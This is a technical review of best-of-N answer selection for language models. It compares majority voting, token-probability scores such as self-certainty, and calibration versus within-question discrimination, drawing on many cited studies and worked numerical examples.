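# Using a Model's Own Internal Signals to Choose Among Its Samples

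## What must a score do to pick the better sample?

Best-of-N selection gets better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model answers the same question N times, and a rule called the selector picks one of the answers. Often the selector relies on a second model trained to grade answers. Another kind of selector needs less compute because it uses only signals from the answering model: how often its answers agree, the probabilities it assigned to its own words, the confidence it states when prompted, and the numbers its layers computed while answering. Such a signal can score very well on the usual measures of confidence and still choose no better than chance, because those measures mostly reward telling easy questions from hard ones, while a selector has to choose between answers to a single question.

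### How one model gives many answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position in the text, it computes a vector of numbers called the hidden state, or activation. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) describes how each layer of the network adds an update to this vector, and how the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one raw number, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives a probability for every possible next token. The model draws a token from this next-token distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the computation.

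A setting called temperature, written $T$, controls how much the draws vary. It divides every logit $z_j$ before the softmax:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

*On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) explains that a small temperature $T$ sharpens the distribution and a large one flattens it. For example, three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at $T=1$. The top token's probability rises to 0.87 at $T=0.5$ and falls to 0.51 at $T=2$. As $T$ approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, and all N samples become the same answer. When $T$ is above zero, sampling a different token early in a solution can lead to a different line of reasoning.

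Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how this randomness affects accuracy. They typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, using four open-weight models. For nearly every question, accuracy followed one of two curves. The model solved some questions every time at temperature zero, and less and less reliably as the temperature rose. On others it failed every time at zero, did best at some positive temperature, and then declined as the output degraded. Questions that fail at zero are a good reason to sample more than once, and many of the easier ones needed only a little randomness to avoid the wrong deterministic answer. But the same randomness also produces new errors, so sampling more than once requires a way to choose among the answers.

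### Four families of signal

Agreement signals count how many samples reach the same final answer. Returning the most frequent answer is called majority vote, or self-consistency, though that answer may come from fewer than half of the samples. Token-probability signals average some property of the next-token distributions over a whole response, such as the log-probability of the sampled tokens or, in self-certainty, the distance of each distribution from a uniform one. Stated-confidence signals come from prompting the model about its own answer. The model either gives a score in words or numbers (verbalized confidence) or judges the answer right or wrong, in which case the score is the probability of the token meaning "correct" (P(True)). Activation signals come from a probe, a small classifier that predicts correctness from hidden states.

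These signals are appealing mostly because they need no trained reward model, answer key or human judge when choosing a sample. A trained reward model often needs as many parameters as the model it grades, as Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) point out in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*. It also becomes unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, and a model can exploit its weaknesses to earn high grades for poor answers. Exact checkers avoid some of these problems but are rare. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, name code with a test suite, proofs with a proof assistant and numeric answers with a key, and note that even a test suite can pass a wrong program. Probes are a partial exception among the internal signals, because someone must first label a batch of answers as right or wrong to train them.

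### What a selector can and cannot change

Suppose a model answers three questions four times each. All four samples are correct on question A, two on question B and none on question C.

| Question | Correct samples | Random pick | Worst selector | Best selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

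Drawing a sample at random scores 1/2 on average, which is the average accuracy of the samples. Every selector scores between 1/3 and 2/3, because its choice affects the result only on B, a mixed question with both correct and incorrect samples.

A selector's ceiling is pass@N, the share of questions with at least one correct sample among N. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* that checking cannot recover a correct answer the model never sampled. The floor, the share of questions where every sample is correct, gets less attention but matters when reading results. A selector that scores 90% may have contributed nothing, because every sample may have been correct on the questions it got right. If only one question in ten has both correct and incorrect samples, a gain of two percentage points overall is a gain of twenty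 points on the questions the selector could affect.

Random-pick accuracy and the ceiling respond differently to more sampling. The expected score of a random choice equals the average of the samples for every N, as *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of decisions under written rules, notes for its own baselines. The ceiling climbs. If each sample is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

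$$1-(1-p)^N .$$

For a question with $p=0.05$, the chance that at least one sample is correct is 19% with four samples and 96% with 64. Extra samples therefore turn hopeless questions, where every sample is wrong, into mixed ones, but they don't identify which sample is right. They widen the gap between the ceiling and the majority vote, which a selector could in principle close. Bay and Yearick call this the identifiability gap, and it consists of answers that the model can produce but cannot pick out.

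The vote's accuracy usually falls between that of a random pick and the ceiling, but this isn't guaranteed. On question B, the correct answer wins with two votes if the two incorrect samples give different answers, and ties if they give the same one. If three of the four samples had shared one wrong answer and the fourth had been correct, the vote would have returned the wrong answer, while a random pick would have been right a quarter of the time.

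These reference points turn a raw accuracy into something more informative, the share of the available gain that a selector captures:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{selector} - \text{random pick}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{random pick}}$$

In the example, a selector that picks correctly three times in four on questions like B would average about 0.58, a recovery of one half. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) treats a large gap with low recovery as a sign that selection is the bottleneck. When recovery is high, any further improvement has to come from better samples. Recovery can be low even for strong graders. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 grade four candidate responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its grades correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 over the whole collection but at 0.27 within a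 prompt, and selecting by them recovered 21% of the gain. Because the judge was an outside model, these results are only a warning about signals a model supplies itself.

### Calibrated, discriminating and useless

Why would a respectable correlation yield so little? The answer lies in what the standard measures of confidence compare.

A score is calibrated if it matches the share of correct answers at every level, so that about 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. Researchers usually report the expected calibration error. They group answers by score, compare each group's average score with its share of correct answers, and average the gaps. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the scores, not their scale. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly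 chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. It ranges from 0.5 for random ordering to 1 for perfect ordering.

Two models can rank answers about equally well and still differ widely in calibration. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, asked several 2025 models for their confidence on 100 very hard competition problems. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same AUROC, 0.706 and 0.699, but their calibration errors were 0.160 and 0.431. Halving every score would ruin a model's calibration without changing which answer scores highest, so AUROC looks like the better guide for selection, though it is still the wrong one if the calculation mixes answers to different questions.

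*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer et al., 2025) describes a thought experiment in which a perfectly calibrated confidence score is useless for choosing among samples. A model answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. The score is 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, its AUROC over all answers is 0.95. But all answers to the same question get the same score, so choosing by score amounts to choosing at random.

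What selection needs is within-question discrimination: how often a score ranks a correct sample above an incorrect sample of the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues, who introduced the measure under that name, define it over pairs. For question $q$, let $R_q^+$ be the set of correct samples and $R_q^-$ the set of incorrect ones, and let $c$ be the score. Then

$$\text{WQD} = \frac{\sum_q \sum_{r\in R_q^+}\sum_{r'\in R_q^-} \mathbf{1}[c(r)>c(r')]}{\sum_q |R_q^+|\,|R_q^-|}$$

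where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the correct sample scores higher and 0 otherwise. Questions whose samples are all correct or all incorrect contribute no pairs and drop out, as they should.

The definition varies in ways that affect the numbers. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives half credit for ties, so a constant score gets 0.5 instead of the 0 given by the formula above. It also computes the figure for each question and then averages over questions. Counting all pairs together would give more weight to evenly split questions. For example, 15 correct and 15 incorrect samples make 225 pairs, while 29 correct and one incorrect make 29.

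Zhou and colleagues also give a small example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are correct, and all ten have a score of 1. Only one answer to the second is correct, and all ten have a score of 0. Pooling the twenty answers gives 100 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer scores higher in 81 pairs, lower in one, and the same in 18, so the AUROC is 0.9. The 18 ties are exactly the pairs that come from the same question, so the score cannot order any of the pairs a selector would face.

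Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the general relation as a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the fraction of correct–incorrect pairs that share a question. In the example it is 0.18, and the within-question part is 0.5. A benchmark with many questions and few samples per question has a $\lambda$ close to zero, so the within-question part has little effect on the AUROC. With one sample per question, $\lambda$ is exactly zero, and the AUROC cannot measure the ability to select, however high it is.

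A score can reach a high AUROC, pooled over problems, by tracking difficulty alone. Bulut took 192,315 public responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and scored each by the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. This score uses nothing from the response it grades, yet its pooled AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 reported in studies of hidden-state probes. Bulut then rebuilt one of those probes, which uses the hidden states of the first four tokens of a response. Its AUROC was 0.849 pooled over problems but 0.496 within problems, no better than chance. Other published probes use later parts of the response and may track more than difficulty, but a pooled AUROC cannot show whether they do.

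A well-calibrated probe can run into the same limit in practice. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one on trivia questions. Its calibration error for the model Qwen3-14B was 0.015, against 0.178 for the confidence the model wrote out. Among samples for the same question, however, the probe's AUROC was only 0.650, and choosing the sample with the highest probe score did about as well as majority vote. The probe therefore gives some signal about which sample is better, but much less than its calibration might suggest.

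### From ranking to choosing

Within-question discrimination is the right kind of measure, but it can differ from a selector's accuracy. The two are equal with one correct and one incorrect sample, because the selector picks correctly whenever the score ranks the pair correctly. With more samples, accuracy depends only on which sample scores highest. Suppose five of ten samples are correct, one incorrect sample scores highest, and the other four incorrect ones score lowest. The score orders 20 of the 25 correct-incorrect pairs correctly, a discrimination of 0.8, but the selector returns a wrong answer. Kang and colleagues warn of such samples with spuriously high confidence, and drawing more samples makes them more likely to appear.

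Coarse scores cause a different failure because they produce ties. The judge in Landesberg's study could use any number from 0 to 100 but produced only about 20 distinct values, and two or more candidates nearly always tied for the top score. The selector then chooses at random among the tied candidates, even if its scores rank the lower ones well.

The result also depends on how a selector uses the scores. Zhou and colleagues describe five samples, four of which give the same wrong answer and score 1 each, while the only correct sample scores 2. Returning the top-scoring sample gives the right answer, but a weighted vote, which adds up the scores for each answer, picks the wrong one by 4 to 2. A selector may therefore do poorly even when its score ranks the samples well. Because the number of samples that share an answer can outweigh their scores, a weighted vote may also succeed with little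 help from its weights.

### Worse than random, better than random, better than the vote

A score can also lead a selector to choose wrong answers more often than a random pick among the model's samples would, which is called entrenchment. The measure of entrenchment is the average of $s_q-p_q$ over the questions, where $p_q$ is the fraction of correct samples for question $q$, and $s_q$ is 1 if the selector's choice is correct and 0 if it is not. Unmixed questions contribute zero. A negative average indicates entrenchment if statistical tests show that the shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance. In the three-question example, a selector that chose wrongly on questions like B three times in four would have an average accuracy of 0.42, compared with 0.50 for a random pick.

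The definition refers to choices because rankings can mislead in both directions. It compares those choices with a random pick from the same samples to account for the model's own error rate. If a model is wrong 70% of the time, a selector that returns wrong answers 70% of the time does no worse than a random pick, so it has not entrenched the model's errors.

There is evidence that a model's own scores can favour wrong answers. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) reports P(True) scores for 192,512 answers by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, to multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The AUROC was 0.47. Of the quarter of answers with the highest P(True), 32.1% were correct, compared with 35.4% of all answers. These figures pool answers across questions, so they do not demonstrate entrenchment. A score could be higher on questions the model usually gets wrong and still rank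 the answers to each question sensibly. The paper attributes the result to a weak model sampling at high temperature.

A score that beats a random pick may still not beat the majority vote. The vote needs almost no computation once the samples exist, so a score that can't improve on it has little practical use where answers are short enough to compare. According to Montgomery and colleagues, an improvement requires the score to favor the majority answer when it is right and the correct minority answer when the majority is wrong. Replacing the majority answer is a rescue if it turns a wrong answer right, and a regression if it turns a right answer wrong. The net gain over the vote is the number of rescues minus the number of regressions. When the vote is already accurate, a score has few chances for rescues and many for regressions.

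Their results show that even a verifier trained to score samples can beat a random pick and still lose to a plain vote. With 32 samples per problem from a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, a single sample was right 51.9% of the time. Choosing the sample that the verifier scored highest raised this to 60.8%, but the plain vote reached 66.6%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the verifier and the vote were about level, at 63.9% and 63.5%.

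Improving on a majority vote by weighting it has proved just as hard. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations beat the unweighted majority after correction for multiple comparisons.

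## When does the most common answer beat a single sample?

The plain majority vote, which none of Althoubi's weighting schemes beat, uses only each response's final answer. It often helps a great deal, but on some questions it does worse than picking a response at random. With enough samples, the outcome depends on whether the model's most likely answer is correct.

### Counting final answers

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. The model samples N responses at a temperature above zero, each with its reasoning written out. A parser extracts the final answer from each response, for example the number after the words "The answer is". A program then returns the most frequent answer.

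Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on a final answer more often than incorrect ones do. One of their examples asks for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, subtracted only the 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled solutions used different reasoning to reach the correct answer, 25.

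Taking the most common of 40 sampled answers raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A version of GPT-3 rose from 60.1% to 78.0%, and the much smaller UL2-20B from 4.1% to 7.3%. PaLM gained less on StrategyQA, a set of common-sense questions, where it went from 75.3% to 81.6%. Five or ten samples were usually enough for most of the improvement. All these figures use greedy decoding as the baseline rather than a random pick among the same samples, so they don't isolate the effect of selection.

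### The vote converges on the likeliest answer

Take one question, and let the model's likeliest answer to it have probability $p_1$ and some rival answer $p_2$. Score each sample +1 if it gives the likeliest answer, −1 if it gives the rival, and 0 otherwise. The expected score is the gap $\Delta = p_1 - p_2$. The rival can tie or win only if the N scores add up to zero or less. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its expectation, gives

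$$\Pr(\text{rival ties or wins}) \le e^{-N\Delta^2/2}.$$

*BARS* (2026) uses this argument to decide when a system has drawn enough samples. It sums the bound over all rival answers, so with K possible answers, the vote fails to pick the most likely one with probability at most $(K-1)e^{-N\Delta^2/2}$, where $\Delta$ is now the gap in probability between the most likely answer and its closest rival. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) applies the same bound to self-consistency.

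The derivation doesn't depend on which answer is correct. With more samples, the vote becomes exponentially less likely to pick anything other than the model's most likely answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, prove bounds for both cases and call the vote a "mode amplifier", where the mode is the most likely answer.

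Two questions, each of which the model answers correctly with probability 0.3, show how much the distribution of wrong answers matters. On the first, seven wrong answers have probability 0.1 each. On the second, one wrong answer has probability 0.4, and the remaining 0.3 is spread over answers so rare that they almost never repeat. The table gives the chance that the selected answer is correct, with ties broken at random. The values for 64 samples use a normal approximation.

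| Selector | Seven wrong answers at 0.1 | One wrong answer at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 30% | 30% |
| Vote of 3 | 34% | 32% |
| Vote of 64 | 97% | 17% |
| Vote in the limit | 100% | 0% |

A vote among three samples slightly beats a random pick even on the second question, because an answer that occurs twice beats any answer that occurs once. The wrong answer's lead decides the outcome only with more samples. The Hoeffding bound is loose here. For the first question, it guarantees nothing at 64 samples and needs about 300 to guarantee an error below 2%. Li and Long use a sharper exponent that depends on the two probabilities as well as their gap. By that measure, separating answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 takes about 2.7 times as many samples as separating answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, even though the gap is 0.2 in both cases.

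A model doesn't need to be right more than half the time for voting to work. The one-half threshold comes from Condorcet's jury theorem, which *Odds Law* (2026) restates for repeated samples. With two possible answers, the majority converges on the truth if each sample is right with probability above one half, and on the error if the probability is below one half. Taubenfeld and colleagues point out that two answers are the worst case, because every wrong sample gives the same answer. With many possible answers, a correct one that appears only 20% of the time can win if the wrong ones all differ.

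The theory also implies that adding samples can't improve the vote's accuracy on every question, contrary to a common description of the method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, states that accuracy "improves monotonically with N", with diminishing returns after about 40 samples. Over a set of questions, as the number of samples grows, the vote's accuracy approaches the fraction of questions whose most likely answer is correct. A random pick's expected accuracy is the average probability of a correct answer. A large vote beats a random pick when the fraction exceeds this average.

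Li and Long drew nine samples for each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500 and counted how often a wrong answer got more votes than the correct one. This happened on 28.4% of the problems with gpt-4.1-mini and 27.2% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In most of these cases, no selector could have helped because none of the nine samples was correct. But on 6.6% of all problems, for each model, the correct answer was among the samples and lost the vote, so a better selector could have chosen it.

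### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

The vote settles after fewer samples when the gap in probability between the two most likely answers is large. In a mixed set of questions, the gains and losses from voting can therefore appear at different sample counts. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the model is right with probability 0.9 on half the questions and 0.4 on the other half.

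| Samples | Easy half | Hard half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.650 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.352 | 0.662 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.317 | 0.654 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |

Going from one sample to three raises accuracy on the easy half more than it lowers accuracy on the hard half. Beyond three samples, accuracy barely improves on the easy half but keeps falling on the hard half.

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found this pattern with GPT-3.5, now several generations old. On AVeriTeC, a set of 500 claims to fact-check with four possible verdicts, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples grew from 2 to 1,000. On one hard claim, the model gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time. They also showed that accuracy can fall before it rises when wrong answers lead by large margins and right answers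 by small ones.

For newer reasoning models, accuracy mostly rises with more votes and doesn't later fall. In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025) collected at least 80 answers per question from 11 open-weight models on four mathematics and science benchmarks, and accuracy generally increased with the number of votes. For GPT-OSS-20B, it was still increasing between 10 and 100 samples on every benchmark, and its estimated limit on AIME 2025 was 90.0%. Even with five samples on AIME 2025, the vote beat a random pick, which fits the gain that Montgomery and colleagues measured on the same competition. These results are also consistent with the theory, because voting loses little accuracy if a model has few questions on which a wrong answer is the most common, or if the correct answer to such questions hardly ever appears.

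A developer with labeled questions can estimate the benefit of voting before drawing many samples. For decisions with two outcomes, *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) shows that checking whether two responses per question are correct limits how accurate voting could be with any number of samples. If the two responses are nearly always both right or both wrong, voting can't help much. If one is often right when the other is wrong, the model's errors vary from sample to sample, and a vote may average them out. The paper reports a case in which the model with the lower single-sample accuracy of two became the more accurate one after voting.

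### A higher average with most questions worse off

Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on many individual questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) counted such questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option questions. The study used 47 questions to form its hypotheses and fixed its predictions and thresholds before analyzing the other 151. It drew 64 samples per question at temperature 0.7 from each of two small models without reasoning training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. A question "backfires" if the expected accuracy of the 64-sample vote is lower than that of a single sample.

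Voting did worse than a single sample on 56.6% of all 198 questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. On the 151 held-out questions, the rates were 60.3% and 65.6%, well above the 33% minimum in the registered prediction. Voting still raised average accuracy over the full set, from 0.342 to 0.369 for Qwen and from 0.273 to 0.313 for Llama.

The two results are compatible because voting can gain more on a question than it can lose. If the correct answer has probability $p$ and isn't the most likely, a large vote loses at most $p$, which must be below one half. If the correct answer is the most likely of four options, the vote can gain up to 75 points. The worst losses in the study were 47 and 46 points, while a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70. Many of the losses must also be small, since a drop in accuracy from 2% to zero counts as a backfire just as a much larger drop does. The backfire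 rate is therefore a count of the questions that voting hurts, and it gives little information about how much accuracy is lost in total.

The average gain is fragile. For Qwen, it disappears on the 151 held-out questions, where a single sample and the 64-sample vote both score 0.318. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) finds a similar split by difficulty, in which voting helps on easy questions but is neutral or harmful on hard ones. Part of this pattern follows from how the study measures difficulty, which is by how often the model answers correctly, since a correct answer that the model rarely gives will seldom win the vote.

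Bahuguna tested a simple rule that uses agreement among the samples to decide how many to vote over. If at least 75% of the first eight samples agree, the rule returns their majority answer. Otherwise, it takes a vote of 64. Qwen scored 0.368 under this rule and 0.369 when it always used 64 samples, while Llama scored 0.312 and 0.313, respectively. None of the 22 settings tried did meaningfully better than the full vote. An oracle that knows the right answers and picks the best number of samples for each question would have reached 0.486 for Qwen and 0.440 for Llama, but these figures are optimistic because the oracle was scored on the same samples it used to choose.

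The rule had little chance of raising accuracy, though. When six of eight samples agree, a vote of 64 will usually return the same answer, so the rule mostly changes how many samples the system draws. It used 63% and 71% as many as the full vote. The registered test of the rule was also weak, with an interval for the share of the oracle's gain it captured that ran from about −89% to 68% for Qwen. The more telling evidence is how often the majority answer was correct at each level of agreement among all the samples:

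| Share of samples behind the majority answer | Qwen: questions | Qwen: correct | Llama: questions | Llama: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to under 50% | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 50% to under 75% | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

For Qwen, high agreement is some evidence that the majority answer is correct, but even then that answer is wrong almost half the time. For Llama, high agreement seems to be no evidence of correctness, although 35 questions are too few to establish that it makes an error more likely. Bahuguna doesn't explain this failure. Using token probabilities didn't make the approach work either, for reasons the next section covers.

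It is unclear how far the findings apply to current systems. Both models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Llama's single-sample accuracy is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. GPQA also uses wrong options designed to be plausible. Bahuguna tried to include three reasoning models, but the hosting service didn't offer one of them, and a fair comparison of the other two would have needed longer responses than the budget allowed. Komiyama and colleagues found that average accuracy rose on GPQA Diamond with a reasoning model, but an average can't show how many individual questions had lower accuracy.

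### Agreement as a sign of correctness

Wang and colleagues had already noticed that PaLM-era models were more accurate on questions where their samples agreed, and suggested using agreement to estimate confidence. This differs from selection because it compares questions to decide which majority answers to trust.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested agreement in this second role on 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Participants in a graduate course had submitted the samples, 50 for each question they were assigned from GPQA Diamond or AIME. Ding correlated the share of samples that gave the majority answer with whether that answer was correct. The rank correlation was positive for all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but only between 0.20 and 0.59. It was higher on AIME, where the answer can be any integer from 0 to 999, than on GPQA,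 where each question has four options.

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, had the least informative agreement on GPQA. In 77% of its results, at least 80% of the samples agreed, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini's samples agreed less often on the same questions, but it was slightly more accurate, and its error rate at that level of agreement was 36%. In the runs that compared prompts, telling mini to reason step by step lowered this error rate from 39% to 28%.

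Some of the agreement between samples on multiple-choice questions comes from the position of the options. Ding took 48 GPQA questions and sampled 50 answers to each with the options in their original order and again in two random orders. If the models had chosen by content, the most common answer should have had the same content in all three orders. It did for only 35% of questions with mini and 56% with GPT-4.1. Both models also chose option D only about 15% or 16% of the time, regardless of its content. Mini's accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.29 after shuffling, although the uncertainty intervals overlap. Ordinary resampling can't remove this bias because every sample uses the same order. Shuffling the options between samples would turn at least part of it into variation that a vote can average out.

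The data have several weaknesses. The participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. Some GPQA questions may also have wrong answer keys, which would make agreement look worse than it is. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions and recorded the versions. GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than mini did, 89% against 82% on average, and both scored 0.48. The difference in correlation was not statistically significant.

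An exploratory check drew ten samples per question from three newer Claude models on 48 GPQA questions. Answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong 43% of the time for Haiku 4.5, 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Opus 4.7. The correlation reached 0.74 for Sonnet, so agreement can be quite informative for some models. The ranking of the three is uncertain because the sample was small and there was no control over temperature.

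Agreement is more dependable as a signal to stop sampling, because an early lead often predicts which answer a larger vote would return. In a simulation on the GPT-4.1 data, Ding found that stopping once a consensus formed used 60% fewer samples without increasing the error rate. On MATH-500, Komiyama and colleagues matched the accuracy of a fixed ten-sample vote with an average of three samples. Both methods save samples by predicting the result of the vote, and they work just as well when that result is wrong. A later section explains why wrong answers gather so many votes.

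### When answers have no fixed form

Exact counting needs answers that can match, such as a number or an option letter. Two good summaries of the same document will almost never be identical, so each would get one vote. One remedy is to group responses by meaning and choose from the largest group. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) shows that this is still a majority vote, but over groups instead of exact answers. The convergence argument then applies to the groups, so the result depends on how the system draws them. Separating paraphrases splits the correct answer's votes, and merging answers that differ in an important detail can give a wrong answer the lead. For code, a system can run all the programs on the same inputs and group those with the same outputs, which avoids having to judge meaning.

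In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) put all the sampled responses into one prompt and asked the model to select the most consistent one. They tested this with eight samples on PaLM 2-L and GPT-3.5, and included a random-pick baseline, which the original self-consistency figures lack. Their benchmarks include MATH, a set of competition math problems, and BIRD-SQL, a set of database-query tasks. On BIRD-SQL, the ordinary vote counts the results of running the queries.

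| Model and task | Random pick | Greedy decoding | Ordinary vote | Universal self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L, GSM8K | 82.9 | 85.7 | 90.4 | 90.2 |
| PaLM 2-L, MATH | 28.0 | 30.8 | 37.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 68.5 | 73.4 | 78.5 | 77.8 |
| GPT-3.5, MATH | 26.3 | 33.2 | 38.0 | 38.1 |
| GPT-3.5, BIRD-SQL | 41.9 | 42.4 | 45.6 | 45.5 |

Where both methods apply, the model's choice did about as well as the count, and on BIRD-SQL it didn't require running any code. A greedy answer was better than a random sample in every row, so voting improves more on a random sample than on greedy decoding.

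TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. On its open-ended questions, asking for the most consistent answer instead of picking one at random raised the share rated truthful from 62.9% to 67.7% with PaLM 2-L, and from 80.6% to 82.5% with GPT-3.5. A trained model rated the answers, so these results are less certain than the math scores. On summaries of government reports, asking for the most consistent response raised a measure of word overlap with an expert's summary from 38.5 to 40.2. Asking for the most detailed response raised it further, to 42.4.

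The method also depends on how well the model can compare many long texts in a single prompt. Shuffling the responses made little difference with eight samples, but with 16, accuracy on GSM8K fell and the model's choices matched the ordinary vote less often. The researchers suggest that the model has trouble with long prompts and counts imperfectly. This would limit the method as the number of samples grows, which is when an exact count becomes more reliable.

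## Do token probabilities point to the better sample?

Majority voting can't choose between responses that are all different, and it counts a careful solution and a lucky guess equally. Token probabilities avoid both problems by giving each response its own score. They also take almost no extra compute, since the model already computes a next-token distribution for every token it writes. But these scores are only a weak guide to which answer to the same question is better. They usually beat a random pick but do worse than majority voting where answers can be matched. Combining them with the vote sometimes improves it slightly.

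### Three scores and what they reward

Suppose a response has $n$ tokens and the vocabulary has $V$. Let $p_i(v)$ be the probability the model gave to token $v$ at position $i$, and let $y_i$ be the token it sampled there. The three common scores are

$$\text{average log-probability}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i(y_i)$$

$$\text{negative entropy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{v}p_i(v)\log p_i(v)$$

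$$\text{self-certainty}=-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{v}\log\big(V\,p_i(v)\big)$$

A response's average log-probability is high when its sampled tokens had high probabilities. Choosing the response with the highest average is the same as choosing the one with the lowest perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Negative entropy is calculated from the whole distribution over possible next tokens, and is highest when a single token has nearly all the probability. At temperature 1, the expected log-probability of a sampled token equals the negative entropy of its distribution, so average log-probability is a noisier version of negative entropy.

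Self-certainty measures how far each distribution is from uniform. It is zero when every token is equally likely, but it can disagree with entropy about which of two distributions is more certain. Take a vocabulary of four tokens:

| Probabilities | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| 0.5, 0.498, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.71 | 2.42 |

In the first case the model puts nearly all the probability on one token, and in the second it splits most of it between two. Entropy is lower in the first case, as expected, but self-certainty is higher in the second because it gives every token the same weight, however unlikely the token is. Making one unlikely token ten times less likely adds about 0.58 to the score here. With a real vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more, nearly all of the score comes from tokens the model would almost never write. High self-certainty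 therefore means that the model gives most of the vocabulary very low probability, but it may still be split between the few tokens that remain.

### Picking the most certain response

Kang and colleagues, who introduced self-certainty as a selector, give an example from GSM8K. One glass costs 5 dollars, every second glass costs 60% of that, and a customer wants 16 glasses. A response with the correct total, 64 dollars, had a self-certainty of 17.81. In another response, each glass cost 60% as much as the one before, which gave a total of 12.50 dollars, and the self-certainty was 17.13. They suggest that averaging over the whole response works because an early mistake also lowers the model's certainty in later steps.

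In their main tests, they drew 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at temperature 0.6 and repeated the experiment five times. They removed responses without an extractable answer, so their baseline, which takes the first remaining answer, is close to a random pick among the usable samples. The table shows accuracy with 64 samples on GSM8K, MATH and CRUXEval-O, a benchmark on predicting the output of short programs.

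| Selector | GSM8K | MATH | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| First extractable answer | 82.08 | 49.09 | 42.93 |
| Highest self-certainty | 88.90 | 56.70 | 45.83 |
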